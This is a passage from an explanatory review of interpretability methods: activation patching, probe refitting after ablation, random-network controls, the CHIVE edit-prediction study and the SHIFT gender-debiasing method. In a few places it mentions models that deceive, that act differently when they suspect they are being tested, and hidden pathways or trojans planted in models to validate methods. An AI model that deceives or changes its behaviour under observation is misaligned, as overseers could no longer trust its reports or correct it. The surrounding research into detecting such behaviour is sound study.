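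Activation patching avoids invented values by copying one from another run. On [4, 5, 6], the network computes $L_3 = 9$ and outputs 15. Copying that 9 into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives $9 + 5 = 14$. The original outputs were 9 and 15, so the patch recovers

$$\frac{14 - 9}{15 - 9} \approx 0.83$$

of the difference. $L_3$ is therefore sufficient to carry most of the difference between these two inputs. Copying $L_1$ recovers the other 0.17, and copying $L_2$ recovers nothing.

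Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour of interest clean and the other one corrupted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that copying a component's value from clean to corrupted ("denoising") tests whether the component is sufficient, and copying from corrupted to clean ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. In the adding network, both directions agree, but they can disagree when a model stores the same value in more than one place. If a second unit also held the sum of the first two numbers, and the output used the larger of the two units' values, copying the 4 into the [4, 5, 6] run would change nothing, because the second unit would still hold 9. $L_3$ would therefore look unnecessary. Copying the 9 into the [1, 3, 5] run would still give 14, so $L_3$ would be sufficient. If the output used the smaller value, the results would be reversed.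 *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with logic gates. Patching in only one direction will miss parts of one kind of circuit.

An interchange intervention also copies a value between runs, but it starts from a hypothesis that predicts the exact result. If $L_3$ holds the sum of the first two numbers, the patched output should be 14. If it holds the sum of the last two, the output should be $1 + 11 = 12$. The network outputs 14, which refutes the second hypothesis and supports the first. Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the prediction. A network that adds perfectly can still score badly if it doesn't add in the way hypothesised. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out every alternative, since a unit that held twice the sum would pass the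 same tests if the output step halved it.

No single result of this kind is strong evidence about a large model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims about a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, replacing the circuit with a simpler one should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. The paper also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

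### Copies that survive an ablation

In a language model, a property seldom has its own unit, so researchers often ablate the direction $\hat{w}$ that a probe has found, computing $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$. They take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it depends on the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually survives the ablation. Researchers can check this by fitting a new probe to the altered activations. If the ablation had removed the property, the new probe would be less accurate than the first.

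Suppose an activation stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first number. Ablating that number leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe then fails, but a new one can recover $y$ perfectly from the second number. If later layers use the first number, the model's performance collapses even though the activation still contains $y$, whereas if they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the model may depend completely on $y$.

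Jiang ran the check on small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks. The three tasks were parity (whether the count of ones so far is odd or even), the depth of nested brackets, and tracking a sequence of permutations. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before deleting the direction and after refitting the probe. For Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On brackets, deleting the direction lowered the model's accuracy by close to a third, although a probe could still read the depth as easily as before.

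The alternative is to delete directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletion removed at most 3.9%. The single-direction test had therefore made information look unused when the models relied on it heavily. In one run of the remaining combination, Mamba on parity, the model still solved the task even though the refitted probe fell to 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

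Two larger pretrained models gave similar results on parity. Repeated deletion reduced performance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while random deletion reduced it by less than 3%. But these models store the target so redundantly that only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. On brackets, deleting 256 random directions alone reduced Pythia's performance by 42%, so the test is much less informative there. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can read.

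A large drop after removing a single direction still shows that later layers depend on that direction. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but it doesn't show that those layers need the property. A null result is limited too. When the imagined team in the pharmacy example subtracted its lie direction and got the same false answers, it learned only that this direction doesn't drive them. To conclude that the model doesn't use the difference between true and false, the team would also have to show that a probe refitted after the subtraction can't detect that difference.

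### States the model never reaches

Patching can also fail by producing the expected output through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. Suppose the adding network only ever receives single digits, so $L_3$ never exceeds 18. Setting $L_3$ to 50 might activate another unit that responds only to larger values. The resulting output would show how the network responds to that setting, but it would not explain how the network adds digits.

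Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often take activations outside the range of ordinary ones. Even combining parts of two real activations can do this. If a network's activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. They found such departures with steering-style differences of averages, with sparse autoencoders, and with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to patch by optimising for the desired output. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. A departure that changes how a later layer works but not the final answer can undermine a claim about that layer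 without affecting a claim about the answer.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can change a network's output without touching the unit that normally carries the signal. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. The three internal units are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value for an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit would have produced the same output, but this patch left that unit unchanged and instead used the difference in the first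 unit to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to attention in layers 7 and 8, which passes on the position of the repeated name, and to later layers that use this signal to pick the other name. The perceptron in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Replacing all its activations with those from a sentence with the names in the other order did not move the model towards "John". Yet replacing them only along a single direction, found by distributed alignment search, removed 47% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. This fell to 13.5% after Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. The same correction made much less difference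 to a direction in the residual stream. Replacing the activations along that direction changed the predicted name in 75% of cases before the correction and 63% after it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks store information. They also think the evidence from real models is weak. Patching the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The percentage of the score gap that a patch removes can mislead, because lowering the probability of "Mary" from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer,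 so three effects of this size together would change it. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues studied facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only carry over that one answer.

They also object to the correction itself. In the copying network, the third unit is plainly the genuine direction, but it keeps only 20% of its effect after the correction. This figure depends on leaving the corrected direction at its reduced length. The misleading direction keeps 40% at its own reduced length. At unit length, which the patching formula assumes, both directions keep their whole effect, because a network with a single output leaves only one direction after the correction. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the correction can separate the two kinds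 of direction, and settling the dispute requires larger models.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B to create cases with a known answer. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching a pathway off shows which patches depended on it. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Some pathways showed up as unusual activity in single neurons. When distributed alignment search was trained on models with these pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through them. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to the nearest real activations did not identify these cases, and on this task it did worse than guessing.

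A check on the later layers worked better. It forces each later neuron back into the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, a subject-verb agreement task where the search could not use the directions that carry the real signal. The check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures may be underestimates. On this evidence, Makelov and colleagues were right that a search by optimisation will exploit a dormant pathway if there is one, but such pathways seem to explain few successful patches in GPT-2 and Pythia.

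### Stating what a test has estimated

Joshi and colleagues think much of the confusion arises because researchers make claims without specifying what their experiments measured. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They blame vocabulary more than bad experiments, since a word like "encodes" can mean that a probe can read some information or that the model uses it. They ask authors to state the quantity they estimated, the interventions they allowed, and the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence.

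For example, one claim is that GPT-2 Small stores the position of the repeated name in one direction of its residual stream after layer 8. To test this, researchers replaced the value along that direction, at the last token, with the value from a sentence that differs only in the order of the names. This changed the predicted name on 75% of prompts.

Several explanations remain. These prompts contain only two names, so the position of one fixes the position of the other. The direction could therefore mean "avoid the second name" or "choose the first", and testing sentences with three names might show which. The patch also doesn't show whether the same information exists elsewhere in the model, or whether GPT-2 uses this direction in other kinds of sentence. Makelov and colleagues narrowed the explanations with a second test. They calculated which direction would most strongly shift the attention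 of the later components that copy the name, without optimising for the model's answer. Patching that direction changed the predicted name in 45% of cases, which supports the view that those components read the signal. A careful claim would be that, in sentences of this form, changing the original direction is usually enough to change which name GPT-2 predicts.

This version leaves out necessity. Joshi and colleagues use that word only for counterfactual claims about a particular input. Such claims are stronger than noising or ablation normally supports, and anyone making one must state what else in the model stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step towards such claims.

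### When correlation is enough

A detector doesn't need causal evidence, and other uses differ in how much they need. *What's your Use Case?* proposes breaking the goal of a causal explanation into separate claims, each with its own kind of evaluation. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish between tasks. A yes-or-no detector needs only a straight boundary between the two classes of activations, even if each direction mixes several properties. Steering requires the group of directions that carries a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating individual elements.

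In the adding network, reading $L_2$ is enough to flag every sum whose first number is above 3, even though the output does not depend on this unit. But changing $L_2$ will not correct a wrong sum, and an account of how the network adds should leave it out. Likewise, a probe that detects when a language model recognises a test is not enough to steer the model to behave the same whether or not it recognises one.

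The usual objection to relying on correlation is that it may not last. Further training could overwrite $L_2$ and break the detector without changing any of the network's sums, so checking those sums wouldn't reveal the failure. Training can't change $L_3$ as freely, because the output depends on it. Joshi and colleagues cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed as evidence against the pragmatic view that success on a well-chosen proxy task is what counts. They argue that such success is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also solve the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

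Causal evidence doesn't remove this risk. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and steering vectors that become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. If a detector's users can collect examples from the conditions they expect, testing it on those examples is a more direct check than testing whether the model uses the signal the detector reads. Causal evidence is more useful when nobody can collect the relevant examples, as with deception by models that don't exist yet. A signal that the deception depends on is then likely to be more reliable than a by-product, although a future model could still deceive in another way.

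## Does the analysis make predictions that could fail?

Researchers usually interpret a layer with a short phrase, such as "this direction represents refusal" or "this feature responds to legal terms". They arrive at the phrase by looking at examples, and they tend to find it convincing if it fits those examples. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that relying on intuition in this way had already produced misleading conclusions. They wanted researchers to use intuition to form hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The third standard likewise requires that an interpretation predict what the model will do on new inputs before anyone looks, and that a plausible rival predict something different.

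### From a label to a forecast

Lee and colleagues describe two labels that fit the same evidence equally well. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", with the masculine "el". The translation is acceptable because Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't give one, but the model may have chosen "el" because it associates doctors with men. Suppose that one neuron controls the choice of "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron then activates on the same sentences whether it responds to doctors or to men. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but not if the neuron responds to men and so only passes on the person's gender.

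Labelling a neuron "male medical staff" fits all the evidence but leaves the question of bias open. A testable claim would be that the neuron responds to doctors of either gender. To test it, the researcher needs sentences of a kind that the training data lacked, and a prediction of how the neuron will respond to each sentence.

| New sentences | If the neuron responds to doctors | If the neuron responds to men |
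|---|---|---|
| 50 about women who are doctors | Active | Inactive |
| 50 about men in other jobs | Inactive | Active |

The researcher should also decide beforehand what counts as success, for example activity on at least 45 sentences in one set and at most 5 in the other. Activity on both sets would mean that either property is enough to activate the neuron, and activity on neither would mean that it needs both. Either result would refute both labels. If the claim is true, the model should also write "el doctor" even when the sentence calls the doctor "she", which anyone can check in the translations.

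The usual automatic test for the labels of sparse autoencoder features is much easier to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a language model gets a feature's label and 100 texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and has to sort them. The label's score is the share of texts the model sorts correctly. On data like that in the translation example, "doctor" and "man" would get the same score. Real text is less extreme, but a random sample will still contain few cases that distinguish two similar labels.

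### Controls with nothing to find

For any finding, one rival explanation is that it has nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance results. The equivalent control for a language model is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

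Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this control well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps at each stage. In a second test they trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which left no relationship between image and label to learn. Plain gradients and GradCAM gave clearly different maps after randomisation, as they should. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps as before, and these looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

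Guided backpropagation therefore could not have explained what those classifiers had learned. The experiment also showed that judging maps by eye is unreliable. With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of randomisation, although the signed importance of the pixels stopped correlating with the original almost at once. Two of the methods passed, so the experiment did not refute saliency maps in general.

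Later work showed that neither passing nor failing a sanity check is strong evidence by itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these images. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), maps of pure noise pass easily.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent input. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each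 autoencoder, then used the labels to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the right ones. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while those from the control were close to chance. For the small models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones.

The labels for the random networks may have been accurate. Even a random network turns "cat" and "dog" into different vectors, which a sparse autoencoder can pick out, so "the word 'cat'" can be an accurate label for a feature of a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not reflect this difference. The study therefore shows that a high average score doesn't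 establish that a sparse autoencoder has found learned computation. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. This is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because the baseline that came closest was only partly random. Each of its dictionary directions could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of at least 0.8), enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was originally at right angles. With fixed random directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the scores, not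 as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Controls like these take little compute, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several that need no retraining, such as shuffling the labels, resetting the weights of one block or rotating the activations at random. If a researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. But comparison with a random network rules out only one alternative explanation, that the result doesn't depend on training. The neuron in the translation example would pass this test because its behaviour does come from training, but the test wouldn't help decide between "doctor" and "man". If several explanations pass every test, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

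### Ratings for whole methods

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against three requirements. A method's claims must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. They must be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. They must also be predictive, meaning that they specify what should happen under untested conditions.

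| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as visible signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, which makes the explanation easy to refute, but the concepts seldom carry over to another task. Attention maps show how much a model draws on each token. Lee and colleagues follow Leavitt and Morcos in regarding these maps as descriptions without a testable claim. Sparse autoencoders are rated poorly for reproducibility, partly because a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat transcripts failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

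No method meets all three requirements, but the ratings are rough. The "yes" for probes seems generous, because Garg's truth probe, trained on "larger than" statements, got nearly every "smaller than" statement backwards on one model. It is also odd to rate a whole method as falsifiable, because the translation example shows how much falsifiability depends on the particular claim. The same neuron can be given a vague label or a precise one. The table gives sparse autoencoders a "maybe" for helping people predict behaviour, and an experiment could test whether they do.

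### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran such an experiment on sparse autoencoders and two kinds of activation reader. They treat an explanation as good if it helps someone predict how the model will behave when the prompt changes, so they don't need to know the true cause. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find out what causes it.

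In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, usually saying 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. If the names mislead Gemma, similar names should too, and with "upper" and "lower" the error rate was 57%. A rival explanation, that the surrounding code confuses Gemma, failed because Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when shown the function alone.

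CHIVE automates this kind of investigation in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.
3. An agent tests possible causes in 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every answer.
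4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations drop out.

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. Each claim is that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. Results in between are left out to limit the effect of sampling noise. With 30 answers per rate, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 50% is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/30}$, or about 13 points. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought each one worth testing. Further filters remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits that change several things at once and results that don't recur, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

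A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads a transcript and a claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it sees nothing else. In the other conditions it can also call one tool up to five times. An activation oracle answers a question about a chosen stretch of the transcript. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at up to 32 positions per call, and a sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features, with labels, at each of up to 32 positions. The score is the AUC, for which guessing would give 0.5. (A claim about a 30-point change is a fairly coarse forecast. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the same pipeline to train an observer that predicts the new rate itself.)

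None of the tools gave any uplift. The results for Gemma, including two other predictors that Karvonen and colleagues tried as a check, were:

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

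The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and token positions for Gemma. At every setting, the AUC with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the transcript-only baseline, and none of these differences was significant. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token at once, which didn't help either.

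The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. In one case, the predictor was right without the descriptions of the activations but wrong with them. A user had asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of another tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

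As in this example, the tools' outputs almost always described both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In the natural-language autoencoder's outputs, a judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by 0.001.

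Karvonen and colleagues note several limits on this result. They let the predictor read activations but not change them or edit the prompt. Editing the prompt would run the experiment that determines the right answer, and changing the activations would come close to doing so. The study therefore provides no evidence about steering vectors or activation patching. All three tools read activations, so the missing causal link may be in the weights, or in the activations in a form that current tools don't reveal. The same kinds of tool have helped in audits of models with planted behaviours, where the planted concept often stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

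We also don't know how accurate predictions could get, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. But there is some evidence that predictions could improve. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on thousands of these experiments. On unfiltered claims about their own behaviour, the trained models beat Opus 4.8 reading the transcript by 0.015 and 0.033. This advantage may not depend on access to a model's own layers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on both models' behaviour, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did.

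Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by trying the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for cases where no such check exists, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. If a tool can't identify the cause of a simple coding error, there is little reason to trust it in those cases. The argument is weaker if such hidden causes leave clearer traces in the activations than ordinary features of a prompt do, as planted behaviours seem to.

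Another defence of activation readers is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its requirements. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the suggestions add much. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a model's behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. Each Claude model made five guesses at the cause, ten times per case. In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10. The people who wrote the descriptions already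 knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation readers can still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts, when nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to describe.

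## Does it improve results on a practical task?

The fourth standard requires success on a practical task, such as making a model more honest or training a classifier that ignores gender, because an interpretation can be true and even lead to correct predictions without being useful. Researchers have tried sparse autoencoders on well over a hundred such tasks, and simpler methods mostly did as well or better. Partly because of these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities in 2025.

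### Why practical success counts as evidence

Samuel Marks argues that practical tasks guard against both illusory and unimportant insights. Researchers now know to compare their results with those from a random network, but they learned this only after being misled by saliency maps. New kinds of claims will bring mistakes that existing controls don't catch. A method built on an illusory insight should fail in practice even if nobody foresaw the mistake.

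As an example of a real but unimportant insight, Marks imagines finding that a numerical quirk makes GPT-2's vector for "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as it should be. Nobody could do anything with this finding. Findings that may contribute a little to a distant goal are harder to judge. For example, some neuroscientists have long hoped for a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing from neuroscience works better than alcohol. An outsider can't tell from the discoveries alone whether the field needs a few more of them or thousands, but could tell if the field produced a serum that worked better than alcohol.

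Success is good evidence only if nothing simpler would have succeeded too. Marks therefore wants interpretability methods to win a "fair fight", in which every method gets the same data and the same access to the model. Someone who uses activations and a set of honest answers to make a model more honest should also try telling the model to be honest, putting the answers in the prompt, and training the model on them. In a "no holds barred" contest, competitors may also obtain anything else that would help, such as new data made for the purpose. Marks asks only for fair fights, even on toy problems, because they provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. However, a method can win a fair fight because the restrictions exclude its best competitors, so the value of a win depends on whether such restrictions occur in practice.

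Stephen Casper proposed an earlier form of the standard in 2023. From what he called an engineer's perspective, an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier seems to respond to dogs. A picture of what activates it only suggests a hypothesis, and showing that it responds more to dogs than to other things is still weak evidence. Casper is satisfied when removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, including unfamiliar ones, and changes nothing else. More generally, he thinks a tool should help people predict how a system will handle unfamiliar inputs, control it through edits, or replace it with something simpler. He checked all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, and found that none tested its method on anything of practical value.

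Casper and colleagues also built a test of this kind by planting 12 hidden triggers, called trojans, in an image classifier. They tried nine tools that generate images to show what a network responds to, and people used those images to pick the right trigger from several options. Even with the better tools, they succeeded less than half the time on average. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper called for a mix of basic science and engineering, partly because, he said, applications show whether the field is making progress. Marks's rule is stricter about alternatives, since removing a "dog" neuron would also have to work better than, for example, retraining the classifier.

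### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks's own example of a fair comparison comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone. The task was to make it rely on profession without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

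Better data would solve the problem, but it isn't always available. In *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks describes a chest X-ray classifier trained on pneumonia cases from one hospital and healthy cases from another. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart, and fixing the data could mean moving sick patients between them.

The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

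1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that affect the classifier most. The effect of a feature $f$ is $m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the classifier's loss on biography $x$ and the first term is its loss with $f$ set to zero. Marks and colleagues estimated this from gradients, because running the model once per feature would take too long. They found 67 features.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
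3. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If wanted, train the classifier further on the original data with the features still switched off.

Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

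| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues could think of only one competing method that obeyed the restrictions, the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. They also tried SHIFT with single neurons in place of features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

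In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025), Tim Hua tested a much simpler alternative to SHIFT. Hua deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on the remaining text. The classifier, which read layer 1 of the model, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, matching SHIFT's best result. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached only 86.5%. Choosing the layer by its score on the balanced biographies would use data that the task withholds, so the 93.7% is fair only if there is some other reason to prefer layer 1. But on a different model, word deletion reached 92.7% using only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them.

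Hua also examined which features accounted for SHIFT's success. Of the 55 features, 10 belong to the stage before the first layer, where a vector encodes only the identity of its token. Switching off only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy, with 72.3% for the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the benefit can therefore be obtained by switching off features that recognise single words such as "she". The other 45 features also have some effect, since 84% is far above the original 61.9%.

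Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected. The original result still shows that switching off features removes enough information to change what a classifier learns, which was not certain beforehand. But it gives little reason to expect SHIFT to succeed where deleting words fails, because on this task SHIFT may be a more complicated way of doing much the same thing. Only a harder task could show whether it can, and Marks suggested one with product reviews.

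One lesson is that a method should be compared with the best alternative that exists, not just the best one the researchers know. Marks and colleagues chose a sophisticated baseline, while Hua started from the data and worked out the least a method would need to succeed. If recognising a few words is enough, the task can't validate a method that is supposed to isolate concepts. What each method requires people to know also matters. Word deletion works only if someone has already noticed that gender is the problem, whereas a person inspecting SHIFT's features might discover it there.

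Marks thinks that when a simple baseline wins, the experiment supports the interpretability method less than it seemed to, and problems that need interpretability are rarer than people had assumed. He thinks the relative weight of these two conclusions depends on the case. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that restrictions like SHIFT's would often arise, because anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could use that effort to collect data instead.

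### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

SHIFT was a single example. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence implies another. They expected the autoencoders' features to help most when training data is poor. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones that fit accidents of the training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit such accidents.

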